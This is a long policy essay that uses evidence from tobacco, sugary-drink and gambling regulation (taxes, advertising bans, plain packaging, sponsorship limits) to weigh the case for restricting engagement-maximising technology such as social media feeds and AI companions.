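# Tobacco, Sugar and Gambling Regulation as Precedents for Restricting Engagement-Maximising Technology

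## Why governments restrict products that people choose to buy

Tobacco, sugary drinks and gambling are legal in many countries, and many adults enjoy them. Governments still restrict them by curbing advertising, setting minimum ages, levying special taxes, and capping how much a shop may sell or a gambler may bet at one time. Many of these rules have lasted for decades, but courts have struck down others, including, in 2014, a New York City limit on the size of sugary drinks. Lawmakers are now turning to the same tools to regulate engagement-maximising technology, which is software tuned to increase how long or how often people use it. Social media feeds are the standard example, and some AI companions (chatbots designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship with the user) are a newer one.

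The argument for restricting products that people choose to buy has to overcome a standard assumption in economics, and so does the argument for restricting technology in the same way. Economists ordinarily work from revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what is good for them by their own standards. Officials know very little about what a stranger enjoys. On this view, an adult who buys a packet of cigarettes knowing the price and the risks must value the cigarettes more than the money and the risk together, so a government that blocks the sale makes the buyer worse off.

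### Four grounds for interfering

The least disputed reason for restricting a product is that it harms people other than the buyer. Economists call a cost that one person's choice imposes on someone else an externality. A smoker's decision to buy cigarettes is not evidence that people nearby want the smoke. But harm to others justifies less restriction than people tend to assume. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), collected American estimates of what a packet costs other people: about 33 cents in general costs, 19 to 70 cents for second-hand smoke, and 42 to 72 cents for the long-run effects of low birth weight. The total was between $0.94 and $1.75 a packet, when state and federal taxes averaged 65 cents. These estimates support a higher tax, but they fall far short of justifying a ban on smoking alone at home.

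A purchase also says little about what buyers want if they did not know what the product contained. Governments can then require labels or punish false claims, which even firm opponents of interference tend to accept. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) remains the classic statement of their position, would have let the state make sellers label poisons, because he thought no buyer could wish not to know. This justification no longer applies once people know the risks, and few smokers can still be unaware that cigarettes kill.

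According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Mill put the burden of proof on those who want to protect an adult of sound mind, but for children he put it on those who object to protection. Young people also predict their own smoking poorly. Gruber and Köszegi report that 56% of American high school seniors who smoked expected to quit within five years, but only 31% of those had done so. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

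The remaining case is informed adults who harm mainly themselves, where the argument for restriction has to rest on self-control. Present bias is the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits more weight than one would want to on reflection. A smoker may sincerely plan on Sunday not to smoke on Monday, then smoke on Monday even though no facts have changed. The resulting harm is an internality, a cost that people impose on their future selves and underweight when choosing. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, also trace internalities to causes such as limited attention and overconfidence, but the debate over cigarettes has mostly been about self-control.

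The bias has a larger effect when people make a choice repeatedly. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005) point out in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, people decide how many crisps to buy each day or week rather than once for a lifetime. A bias too small to matter in a single decision about the coming year can tip each of these small decisions the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a smoker expects pleasure worth 14 from a packet of cigarettes that costs 6 and will do them harm worth 10 in later years. Buying it is a mistake, since 14 − 6 − 10 = −2. But when deciding whether to buy, the smoker counts only 70% of the later harm, so they calculate 14 − 6 − 7 = 1 and buy the packet.

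A charge of 3 per packet turns the apparent gain of 1 into an apparent loss of 2, so the smoker doesn't buy the packet, as they would have wanted on reflection. The charge equals the part of the harm that the smoker leaves out, so anyone with this degree of bias now decides as if they had counted the harm in full.

The next customer has no bias and simply likes cigarettes more, with a pleasure of 18. Before the charge, this customer gains 18 − 6 − 10 = 2 from buying. The charge lowers that to −1, so the customer doesn't buy and loses the gain of 2. If the shop serves one customer of each kind, this loss cancels out the loss of 2 that the charge prevents for the biased customer. The charge does more good than harm only if mistaken buyers outnumber the others or make larger mistakes than in this example.

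A charge of 1.5 would handle these two customers better, because it would stop the first and not the second. However, it would not stop a biased smoker whose pleasure is 15, who expects to gain 2 before the charge but actually loses 1. No single charge sorts everyone correctly, because sellers cannot tell who is biased. A ban sorts them worse, because it would also deprive an unbiased smoker whose pleasure is 30 of the 14 they gain from the packet. Under a charge of 3, that person would still buy, and the treasury could return the 3 to the public.

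The example simplifies O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, in which the buyer underweights the price as well as the later harm (they note that their conclusions do not depend on this). Their main result is that a small tax nearly always does more good than harm. In the example, a tax of 0.1 deters biased smokers whose pleasure is between 13 and 13.1, sparing each a true loss of about 3. It also deters unbiased smokers whose pleasure is between 16 and 16.1, but they lose at most 0.1 each because they were already close to indifferent.

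The best tax rate depends on quantities that are hard to measure. If the later harm is twice the price and half of all consumers give future costs 95% of their proper weight, O'Donoghue and Rabin put the best tax at 7.5% of the price. If that weight is 90%, the best tax roughly doubles, to 14.9%. In their analysis, if the government returns the revenue equally to everyone, people with good self-control may gain on average because they buy less, while people with poor self-control may lose if the tax doesn't reduce their purchases enough.

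### The case for leaving buyers alone

Mill objected to taxing alcohol solely to discourage people from buying it, however small the tax. He argued that such a tax differs from a ban only in degree, because it bans the product for those who cannot afford the new price and penalises the tastes of those who can. He accepted taxing alcohol for revenue. Since the state has to tax something, he thought stimulants such as alcohol were a good place to start, up to the rate that raises the most money. He rejected limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, because he thought it treated working people like children.

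These verdicts rest on a view close to revealed preference. Mill wrote that a man's voluntary choice is "evidence that what he so chooses is desirable" to him, or at least endurable. Evidence is weaker than proof, and Mill allowed some exceptions. He thought someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge should be warned and then left free to cross, unless that person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Someone who believes in present bias might try to stretch that last exception to cover many more cases, though Mill seems to have meant something more acute than an ordinary craving.

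Mill was much less sure that sellers should be free. He held that people must be free to gamble, but could not decide whether someone should be free to keep a gambling-house and make a living from encouraging them. He called drink dealers' interest in promoting excess a real evil that justified restrictions which would otherwise infringe liberty. This concession is relevant to most modern rules, which bind companies and leave customers unpunished. But such rules can still be paternalistic, meaning that they restrict people's choices for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes a ban on making cigarettes as "impure" paternalism, because the law interferes with the manufacturer to protect customers who have agreed to the risk.

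Mill defended the freedom to choose badly, but the economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, doubted that addicts do choose badly. In their model, each use of an addictive good adds to a stock of past consumption. A larger stock makes the next dose more attractive and, if the good is harmful, reduces the pleasure from a given dose. The consumer foresees both effects and weighs the good against its full price, which is the money price plus the value of all the future damage. Some people still buy it, and some of them spiral into heavy use while following a consistent plan.

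Becker and Murphy answered the obvious objections to their theory. They accepted that addicts are often miserable, but argued that misery frequently led them to the drug and that taking it away would make them more miserable still. They explained smokers' repeated failures to quit as a search for a less painful method. They saw no difference between smokers who say they want to stop but cannot and single people who say they want to marry but cannot, because both will act when the benefits sufficiently exceed the costs.

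Their definition of rationality is loose enough to include people who care very little about the future. In the worked example, the smoker counts 70% of the later harm. If the smoker would also count 70% in a calm moment, that is how much the future matters to them, and there is no error to correct. If they would want to count all of it, they are making an error. The purchase is the same in both cases, so evidence of an error has to come from something other than the purchase.

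### Replies from economists and a philosopher

Some economists reject the assumption that people always choose what is best for them. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) wrote in *Studying Optimal Paternalism* that economists "will and should be ignored" if they continue to insist that becoming a heroin addict must be optimal for anyone who chooses it.

Gruber and Köszegi looked for evidence in the period between the day an American state enacts a cigarette tax and the day the tax takes effect. They measured monthly smoking from birth records, which state whether the mother smokes, and found that smoking fell before the price rose. This rules out the idea that smokers ignore the future altogether, and to that extent it supports Becker and Murphy. But when Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to the Becker–Murphy model, it predicted the same early fall, so they could not determine from their data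 which version was correct.

Gruber and Köszegi relied on indirect evidence that smokers' plans are inconsistent over time. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette beyond their daily limit. Someone who expects to give in has a reason to make smoking more painful, but someone whose plans are consistent does not. More than half of serious attempts to quit also fail within a week. Smokers experimenting with different methods could explain some of these failures, but Gruber and Köszegi found it implausible that smokers learn so slowly. They acknowledge that they have not proved the inconsistency. The dollar bills are the better evidence, because searching for a less painful way to quit does not explain why smokers would penalise themselves.

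The size of the justified tax depends on which model is right. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi valued the 6.1 years of life that a typical smoker loses at $30.45 a packet, roughly a hundred times the usual estimate of the cost to others. They calculated that even a mild present bias, with everything beyond the current month weighted at 90%, justified a tax at least a dollar higher. The exact figure depends heavily on how quickly the habit is assumed to fade. Their calculations range from $0.33 to $2.89, but they excluded the lowest value because smokers in their data adjusted to new prices too fast to fit it.

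They also had to decide whether to count a smoker's long-run wishes or immediate ones. They chose the long-run wishes, arguing that a smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would vote in line with them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a reply by a writer who shares the long-run self's dislike of smoking but rejects the tax because he thinks smokers should be free to choose whether to act on that dislike. Measuring present bias could not resolve his objection, because he would oppose the government making this decision even if it decided correctly.

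The philosopher Sarah Conly attacks this objection in *Against Autonomy*. She argues that we respect people's choices because we believe they reason well about their own lives, and that psychology has shown they often don't. If a friend is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't listen, a decent person would grab the glass. Conly thinks many everyday choices are like this one, and she would ban cigarettes and make restaurants serve smaller portions. She finds gentler methods too weak. Public education has not stopped people from taking up smoking, and about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite high prices. She considers "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any, both manipulative and ineffective. She would accept any paternalistic rule that does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden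 of being told what to do as a harm.

The 20% figure is weaker evidence than Conly suggests. A well-set tax should leave some people smoking, those whose pleasure is 30 in the example above, and a count of remaining smokers cannot show how many are in that group. Conly answers that most smokers wish they had never started. This is a better argument, but smokers can have that wish without wanting someone to take their cigarettes away now. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, develops this objection, arguing that throwing away a smoker's cigarettes over the smoker's protests is disrespectful even if the smoker hopes to quit. Conly would not punish smokers, but the essay predicts that a ban on manufacture would eventually lead to punishing them anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin share much of Conly's view of human weakness but are closer to her critics on method. They expect an outright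 ban to be the best policy only rarely, given how little officials know about individuals.

### What each tool acts on

The tools differ in which part of a purchase they change, and so in what they cost someone who was choosing well.

| Acts on | Older examples | Digital examples | Cost to someone choosing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Advertising bans, health warnings | Warning labels on social media | Some lost information about products |
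| Access | Minimum ages of sale | Minimum ages for accounts | Proving one's age; everything, for those under the line |
| Quantity | Portion caps, stake limits | Daily time limits | Inconvenience, or a second purchase |
| Price | Taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks | Few, since most feeds are free to use | The tax, or a purchase forgone |
| Design | Less nicotine in each cigarette | Feeds that do not select posts from data about the user | A product that may please less |

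In the worked example, a warning changes the 70% weight the smoker gives to later harm, and a tax raises the price of 6. Only a design change can reduce the later harm of 10 itself. If a manufacturer could cut that harm to 7 and leave the pleasure at 14, the biased smoker would truly gain 1 from buying, and there would be no need to prevent the purchase. If the change also cut the pleasure to 12, the purchase would still be a mistake, but a smaller one.

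### Three legal questions

Three questions recur when companies challenge these rules in court: who may make the rule, whether it burdens speech, and whether it is proportionate. A legislature can delegate rule-making power to an agency, but the agency may then decide only what the grant covers. Speech questions arise with advertising bans, compulsory warnings and, more contentiously, limits on how a feed selects posts. A rule is proportionate if its benefits justify what it restricts and no milder rule would work as well. European courts often apply this test directly, while US courts address many of the same issues through levels of scrutiny. US courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech for its content. The government must then show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral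 laws, which burden speech regardless of what it says, and a similar test to most limits on commercial speech, meaning advertising and other speech that proposes a sale. Under these tests, the government needs an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than that interest requires. A tax or sales limit that does not burden speech usually faces only rational-basis review, in which the court asks little more than whether lawmakers could have had a sensible reason for it.

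## How advertising bans work and what they have achieved

An advertising ban leaves a product on sale, so it can reduce harm only if advertising makes people consume more than they otherwise would. Tobacco companies have long denied that their advertising does this. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* quotes a Philip Morris executive who said in 1971 that television advertising was "never designed to create new smokers" and mainly moved people from one brand to another. If he was right, a ban would save the companies money without changing how much people smoke.

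According to *The Impact of Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship* (2023), by the health campaign group Tobacco Free Center, advertising encourages young people to try cigarettes, leads smokers to smoke more each day, makes them less willing to quit and draws former smokers back. The group says advertising also undermines public health campaigns by making smoking look socially acceptable.

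The strongest evidence concerns whether advertising leads people to start smoking. The systematic review *Impact of tobacco advertising and promotion on increasing adolescent smoking behaviours* drew on studies that followed adolescents over time. The more tobacco promotion adolescents had seen, the more likely they were to start smoking. The studies varied in how well they accounted for other differences between the adolescents, and a teenager already curious about cigarettes may notice more advertisements for them.

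### Why closing one channel does little

*The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) bases its argument on the diminishing returns of advertising. Suppose an industry spends 1 million in each of ten channels, such as television, magazines and posters. In every channel, the first million wins 100 new customers, the second 60, the third 30, and further spending wins none. The industry starts with 1,000 new customers. If the government closes one channel, the industry moves that million to another, where it wins 60 customers instead of 100, so the total falls only to 960. Closing five channels reduces the total to 800, and closing nine, which leaves all 10 million in a single channel, reduces it to 190.

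Saffer uses the same idea to explain why most studies of national advertising budgets find no effect on consumption. Tobacco and alcohol companies spend about 6 to 9% of sales revenue on advertising, compared with about 3% for the average American firm. At that level, small changes in spending have no visible effect. Studies of local markets, where spending varies more, generally find that advertising raises consumption. A sceptic can read the national studies more simply, as evidence that the advertising never attracted new customers.

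A ban may also change prices, though economists disagree about whether it raises or lowers them. Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that companies compete less once they cannot advertise, so prices rise and people smoke less. But if advertising persuades smokers that one brand is worth more than another, a ban could push companies to compete on price instead, and lower prices would increase sales.

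### The American broadcast ban of 1971

In 1967 the American broadcasting regulator, the FCC, decided that its fairness doctrine, which made stations present both sides of a controversial issue, applied to cigarette advertising. As a result, broadcasters carried anti-smoking messages free of charge alongside cigarette commercials for three and a half years. In 1970 the three main networks aired 1,560 of these messages, worth $75 million, or about a third of the value of the commercials, according to *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981).

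Congress then banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971. Once stations stopped running these commercials, they no longer had to air anti-smoking messages, and the number of such messages fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level. Stations broadcast many of the remaining ones when few young people were watching.

Doron thinks the industry got what it wanted. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, had told the Senate that the industry would withdraw broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress waived the antitrust laws. The companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and new rivals lost their main way of becoming known nationally. Doron reports that cigarette consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year while the free anti-smoking messages ran, and that total sales rose by 2.5% a year in the five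 years after the ban. The two rates are not directly comparable, because population growth accounts for part of the rise in total sales.

Lewit and colleagues had better data on teenagers, from a national health survey that interviewed 6,768 people aged 12 to 17 between 1966 and 1970, about a third of them before the free messages began. After adjusting for cigarette prices and family circumstances, they found that the smoking rate was 3 percentage points lower once the messages were on air. An extra hour of television a week raised a teenager's chance of smoking by 1.1 points before the messages began, but by only 0.3 points while they ran. One would expect this pattern if the messages were working, although the survey covered too short a period to separate their effect from an underlying trend.

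From these results, Lewit and colleagues predicted that the ban would lower teenage smoking by about 0.6 points between 1970 and 1974, but smoking rose by 0.4 points. They attributed the difference to cigarettes becoming about 6% cheaper relative to other goods over those years, which they estimated was enough to add a full point. They concluded that the ban was neither better nor worse for teenagers than the free messages it ended.

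Cigarette advertising spending recovered after the 1971 broadcasting ban, though studies disagree about how quickly. *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior* (Gallet, 1999) describes a shift from broadcasting to print. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) finds that spending dropped sharply but passed its old level within five years, whereas Doron (1979) reports that it stayed below its earlier average for five years. The US government's Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health heard evidence of a similar shift after a 1998 legal settlement removed cigarette billboards, with companies moving money into shop displays and magazines, particularly magazines with many young readers.

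### Comprehensive tobacco bans

*Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) compared countries that banned tobacco advertising in a few channels with countries that banned it in nearly all of them, using data from 22 rich countries over 20 years. It adjusted for tobacco prices, income and unemployment, as well as for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while partial bans had little or no effect.

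Nelson's *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* studied 20 such countries from 1970 to 1995 and found no effect from bans of any strength. Nelson raises three problems with the earlier work. First, it assumed that the pattern of cigarette demand stayed the same, but his tests show that it changed from 1985. Second, smoking fell over these years while bans multiplied, and any two series with steady trends can look related, so he compared yearly growth rates instead of levels. Third, falling smoking may cause bans. As fewer people smoked, especially men, politicians found it easier to restrict tobacco advertising, so the strictest countries may be the ones where smoking was declining anyway. Nelson therefore estimated what leads countries to adopt bans, then used the predicted bans in place of the actual ones.

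Reverse causation is a serious concern, and adjusting for country and year does not remove it. But Nelson's method may miss a real effect. If a ban works by reducing the number of teenagers who start smoking, total consumption changes very slowly, because most smokers in any given year started before the ban. Comparing growth in consumption from one year to the next could easily fail to detect such a gradual change.

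Governments restricted tobacco advertising while economists were still debating the effects. The European Union had already banned tobacco commercials on television, and a 2003 directive extended the ban to the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. It left posters and cinemas to national governments. The EU's Court of Justice had annulled an earlier, broader directive in 2000, so nobody could test Saffer and Chaloupka's prediction that it would cut consumption by about 6.9%.

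Article 13 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, obliges each member country to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, as far as its constitution allows. To explain why the ban must be complete, WHO (2017) quotes Saffer's warning that companies banned from advertising in one or two media will "simply shift" their spending to other media, with no effect on overall consumption.

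Many parties to the treaty have not complied. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal *Tobacco Control*, reported in January 2025 that only 17 of the 182 parties had banned every type of promotion on the researchers' list, and that 37 had banned none. *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026) counts at least 68 countries with comprehensive bans, presumably because it uses a looser definition. It also cites a comparison of 66 countries in which comprehensive bans reduced consumption by 11.7% and partial bans had no significant effect.

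*Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* (2015) examined four reviews of this research and found that none showed a clear reduction in smoking. The newest meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), is more positive. It pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants. Bans were associated with 20% lower odds of being a smoker (95% confidence interval 5% to 32%) and a 37% lower risk of starting (18% to 52%).

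A 20% cut in the odds of smoking reduces the number of smokers by less than 20%. If 25 people in 100 smoke, the odds are 25 to 75, or one to three. Cutting those odds by 20% leaves about 21 smokers in 100, a fall of roughly a sixth.

Saad and colleagues found no link between bans and quitting, which would make sense if advertising mainly recruits new smokers. However, only three studies measured quitting, and researchers lost track of many of the participants. Most of the 16 studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, so Nelson's worry about reverse causation applies to them as well. Their results also varied far more than chance would explain. Most of the studies covered partial bans, and Saad and colleagues think that comprehensive bans would do more. That fits Saffer's theory, but it also implies that partial bans have some effect, whereas Saffer found that they achieve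 almost nothing.

### Plain packaging

After Australia banned nearly every other form of tobacco promotion, the packet still worked as an advertisement. From 1 October 2012, manufacturers had to put all tobacco for the Australian market in plain packs of a single drab colour, with the brand name in a standard typeface and much larger graphic health warnings. The Australian Government's *Tobacco Plain Packaging PIR* (2016), the official review of the policy, reports that a health taskforce warned in 2008 that the decline in smoking was flattening out.

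For the review, the economist Tasneem Chipty analysed surveys of individual Australians from January 2001 to September 2015. She compared how many people smoked after the change with how many would have smoked if earlier trends had continued. She estimated that average smoking prevalence over the 34 months after the change would otherwise have been 0.55 percentage points higher, or about one more smoker for every 180 adults (Chipty, 2016, *Addendum to Appendix A*). In her main report for the Australian Government, she attributes the difference to plain packs and larger warnings together, because both were introduced at the same time.

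The estimate depends on how fast smoking was projected to fall. The critical blog Velvet Glove Iron Fist (2016) objects that the projected decline is too shallow because smoking changed little in the first few years of the data. Compared with the trend from 2006 onwards, smoking fell no faster in the first year or so of plain packaging, and the decline sped up only slightly around the end of 2013. Australia raised tobacco tax in December 2013, which could explain that change.

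*Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?* (2020) also reports no significant effect on prevalence, using data from a longer period after the change. Australian households spent less on tobacco but consumed more of it each week. Smokers may have switched to cheaper brands when the expensive ones lost their distinctive packs, as some economists had predicted. Other critical findings are weaker. A reply published by the Tasmanian Times points out that one such study did not account for New Zealand's tobacco tax rises, the largest in that country's history.

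Plain packs make cigarettes less attractive. *Tobacco in Australia*, an online reference work, reports that 70% of Australian smokers disliked the look of their pack in 2018, compared with 53% in England, which has plain packs but smaller picture warnings, 25% in Canada, which had not yet introduced plain packs, and 8% in the United States. It is much less certain whether disliking the pack leads many people to quit or stops many from starting.

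### Gambling

European governments have copied the tobacco model for gambling, but most of them have left some channels open.

| Place | Main restrictions | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Nearly all advertising from 2018; sponsorship from 2019 | Odds-comparison pages; sports-news brands that share a bookmaker's name |
| Belgium | Most media from July 2023; stadiums from 2025; sports clubs from 2028 | Some club sponsorship until 2028 |
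| Netherlands | Television, radio, print and outdoor advertising from July 2023; sports sponsorship from July 2025 | Online advertising, if at least 95% of those reached are 24 or older |
| Spain | Broadcasts outside 1am to 5am; shirt and stadium sponsorship | Celebrity advertising and promotions for new customers, after a court ruling in 2024 |
| English Premier League | Fronts of matchday shirts from the 2026–27 season | Sleeves, training kit, pitchside boards, social media |

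Spain's government restricted gambling advertising by decree in 2020. The Supreme Court struck down several of the restrictions in 2024 because they needed a clearer basis in a law passed by parliament. Bookmakers may again use famous people in their advertisements and advertise more freely on social media, except where minors are concerned.

Italy has the broadest ban, but its record is poor. Gamblers there staked about €107 billion in 2018 and about €148 billion in 2023. This increase makes it hard to believe that the ban greatly reduced total gambling. It does not prove that the ban failed, because online betting was growing in many countries and the total includes winnings that people bet again. Promotion also continued in other forms. The Italian regulator allowed websites to publish odds for information, and bookmakers created sports-news sites with names similar to their own. One of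 these, Betsson.sport, became the main shirt sponsor of the football club Inter Milan in 2024.

Online promotion is harder to police because bookmakers can leave it to affiliates, who run websites or social media accounts and earn a commission for each customer they refer. In 2022 the Italian communications regulator fined Google €750,000 over gambling promotion on YouTube, and Google challenged the fine in court.

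#### The Premier League's shirts

Researchers have measured displacement most closely in England. In 2023 the Premier League's clubs agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts after the 2025–26 season. The agreement applied only to shirt fronts and let clubs sign new deals before the deadline, according to the lawyer Dunn. A separate voluntary rule, the "whistle-to-whistle" ban, already kept betting commercials off television around daytime matches, but it did not cover logos inside the stadium.

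The University of Bristol's *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (2024) counted 10,999 gambling messages in coverage of the opening weekend in 2023 and 29,145 a year later. The university's *Thousands of gambling ads found to breach rules during Premier League* reported 13,262 in 2025 during the period that the whistle-to-whistle rule was supposed to protect, up 32% in a year. The BBC's *One match, over 5,000 gambling ads* reported 5,262 in a single match that August, Manchester City's win at Wolves.

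The same team predicted the effect of the shirt agreement fairly accurately. In the University of Bristol's *Government urged to protect football fans*, they noted that only 9.6% of the gambling messages in live broadcasts appeared on shirt fronts. Gallagher (2026), in *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact*, describes their study of seven live matches, 30 hours of sports news and talk radio, and the social media posts of ten gambling brands after the new season began. Removing shirt-front logos had reduced the messages in live matches by an estimated 10.5%. Meanwhile, branding on sleeves and training kit had risen by 362%, and pitchside boards accounted for 72% of the messages in live play.

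The weekend's total of 15,571 was lower than in 2024 but 42% higher than in 2023. Much of the decline came from fewer "lead-ins", the sponsor announcements around programmes. These counts cover what appeared on screen or air over one weekend, so they don't measure whether anyone bet less. They also exclude what children see later. SBC News (2026), a gambling trade publication, reports research on the gambling brands in match highlights on YouTube, which 81% of British children aged 3 to 17 watch regularly.

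#### Lost income and unlicensed bookmakers

Clubs and bookmakers had warned that a ban would cost football money. *Premier League shirt reset opens door to finance tech and AI brands* (Brown, 2026) reports that 11 of the 20 clubs had a betting company on the shirt in each of the last two seasons before the change, and that some clubs then struggled to sell the space at the price they wanted. Total income from shirt fronts still rose by 8% to £444 million. According to *Premier League shirt revenues rise as clubs replace betting money* (Brown, 2026), eight clubs replaced betting deals worth £67 million with others worth £75 million. The six richest clubs gained most. Betting companies sharply cut their overall sponsorship spending, which suggests that sleeves and training kit were a poor replacement for the shirt front.

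The industry also objects that licensed bookmakers need advertising to keep customers away from illegal ones. The Netherlands offers some support for this. The Dutch regulator estimated that roughly half of the money people lost to online gambling in the first half of 2025 went to unlicensed sites, although more than nine in ten players used licensed ones. But the Dutch government had also tightened deposit limits and raised gambling tax by then, and both give heavy gamblers a stronger reason to leave licensed sites than a lack of advertisements does.

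In England, unlicensed bookmakers advertise too. Brown (2026) reports in *Premier League clubs face sponsorship hit from gambling clampdown* that half of the Premier League's clubs had deals with bookmakers that hold no British licence, up from six earlier in the summer. As the shirt agreement took effect, some of these companies moved their advertising to sleeves and pitchside boards. The British government has consulted on banning sponsorship by unlicensed bookmakers and is preparing legislation for 2027. Such a ban would answer the objection because licensed bookmakers could still advertise.

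#### Australia's new limits

Australian restrictions in 2013 and 2018 reduced betting advertisements during live sport, and the industry responded by buying time in general programmes (Quiggin, 2026, *The strongest ever gambling reforms*). In 2023, a parliamentary inquiry chaired by the Labor politician Peta Murphy recommended a complete ban on online gambling advertising. The government chose a narrower reform, which parliament passed in August 2026 (Dawson, 2026, *Australian Parliament passes Interactive Gambling Amendment Bill*).

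The new law limits television to three gambling advertisements an hour between 6am and 8:30pm but, as Quiggin points out, does not limit their length. Three one-minute advertisements would fill up to a fifth of the advertising time in a typical hour on commercial television, so companies could keep much of their present airtime. Free-to-air television still receives about two thirds of the industry's advertising spending, which AdNews' *Gambling advertising laws tightened further* (2026) puts at A$187.75 million in 2024, down from A$239 million in 2023.

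The law also bars companies from sending special offers directly to customers in the first 14 days after they register, or for three months after they leave BetStop, the national register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling. The government also added a register on which people can opt out of gambling advertisements, despite warnings that it would be ineffective (Evans, 2026, *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register despite inquiry warnings*). An opt-out could help gamblers who know that they will give in later, like the smokers in the previous section who tore up dollar bills. It is little use to viewers at the age when people are recruited into gambling, because they have no reason yet to think that they need it.

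### Food

Bans on food advertising usually protect children and leave companies free to advertise to adults. The oldest is in Quebec, which since 1980 has banned nearly all commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, including for food. French-speaking families in Quebec mostly watched local channels, while English-speaking families could watch channels from outside the province. *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (Dhar and Baylis, 2011) therefore compared French-speaking households with children against English-speaking and childless households, and against households in Ontario. The ban reduced the chance that an affected family bought fast food in a given week by 13%. This is some of the best evidence on any advertising ban, because a general decline in fast food would have affected the comparison families too. However, it comes from the 1980s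 and early 1990s, when a provincial government could still control most of what children watched.

Chile's 2016 law covers foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Companies may not aim advertisements for these foods at children under 14 or put cartoon characters on the packets, and since 2018 they may not advertise them on television between 6am and 10pm. *Evaluating the impact of Chile's marketing regulation of unhealthy foods and beverages* (Dillman Carpentier et al., 2020) found that the first stage alone reduced the number of these advertisements seen on television by 44% for preschool children and 58% for adolescents. *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising* (Taillie et al., 2020) estimated that households bought 24% less of the sugary drinks covered by the law than earlier trends would have predicted. But black warning labels were added to these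 drinks and schools stopped selling them at the same time, so it is not known how much of the reduction came from the advertising restrictions.

London provides a cleaner test of advertising alone. In February 2019 Transport for London, which runs the city's buses and underground trains, stopped accepting advertisements for foods high in fat, salt or sugar. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement of high fat, salt, and sugar products* (Yau and colleagues, 2022) compared the shopping of nearly 1,000 London households with that of a similar number in the north of England. The London households bought about 1,000 fewer kilocalories a week from these foods than expected without the restrictions, a drop of 6.7%, and 19% fewer from chocolate and sweets. These effects are surprisingly large for restrictions on one channel, since Saffer would expect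 a partial ban to achieve little. The estimate relies on shopping in London otherwise following the same trend as in the north, and it would be too high if Londoners were already turning to healthier food for other reasons.

Advertisers had also warned that the policy would cost Transport for London a lot of money. Instead, the network's advertising income rose slightly in the first year, and Premier League shirt income also rose later. In both cases the space was valuable enough for other advertisers to want it.

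The United Kingdom extended the idea to national media on 5 January 2026. Companies can no longer advertise "less healthy" food and drink on television before 9pm, or pay to advertise it online at any hour. The government expects this to remove 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and to prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. Both forecasts depend on companies not finding equivalent ways to reach children.

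The rules leave companies several ways to keep advertising. They apply only to advertisements that feature an identifiable less healthy product, so a burger chain may still show its logo, restaurants and slogan. Supporters of this exemption, which food companies had sought, say it lets firms promote healthier ranges and avoids punishing a whole brand for some of its products. Critics reply that children who see a famous logo know what it sells. Transport for London had dealt with this by requiring food brands to feature a healthier product in their advertisements. The national rules also exempt businesses with fewer than 250 employees, posters, radio, and content companies post on their own websites and social media accounts without paying to promote it.

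### A product that is free and advertises itself

Cigarette companies have to pay others to reach new customers, but social media companies often don't, because their users invite friends, share links that open in the app and make the app look normal by using it. Notifications then remind existing users to return. The main functions of tobacco advertising are to recruit people, prompt them and make use look normal, and social media companies can do all three without buying advertisements. A ban on paid promotion would therefore be an extreme form of partial ban, because it would leave the most effective channels open and free.

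A comprehensive ban would have to cover those channels too. Governments could treat rewards for inviting friends like the commissions bookmakers pay to affiliates, and could restrict notifications users haven't asked for. But they could hardly treat a teenager's recommendation to a friend as advertising. Rules on notifications would change how the product works, so companies would probably fight them on the grounds that they regulate design rather than advertising.

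A ban on paid promotion might matter more for AI companions than for social networks. Most people already know the big social networks, and a ban would protect those networks from new competitors, as Doron thinks the 1971 ban protected the big cigarette companies. Makers of companions are still competing for their first customers, and a new service has few users to recommend it, so an early ban could slow its growth. But the ban would also favour companies that can promote a companion inside an app that millions of people already use.

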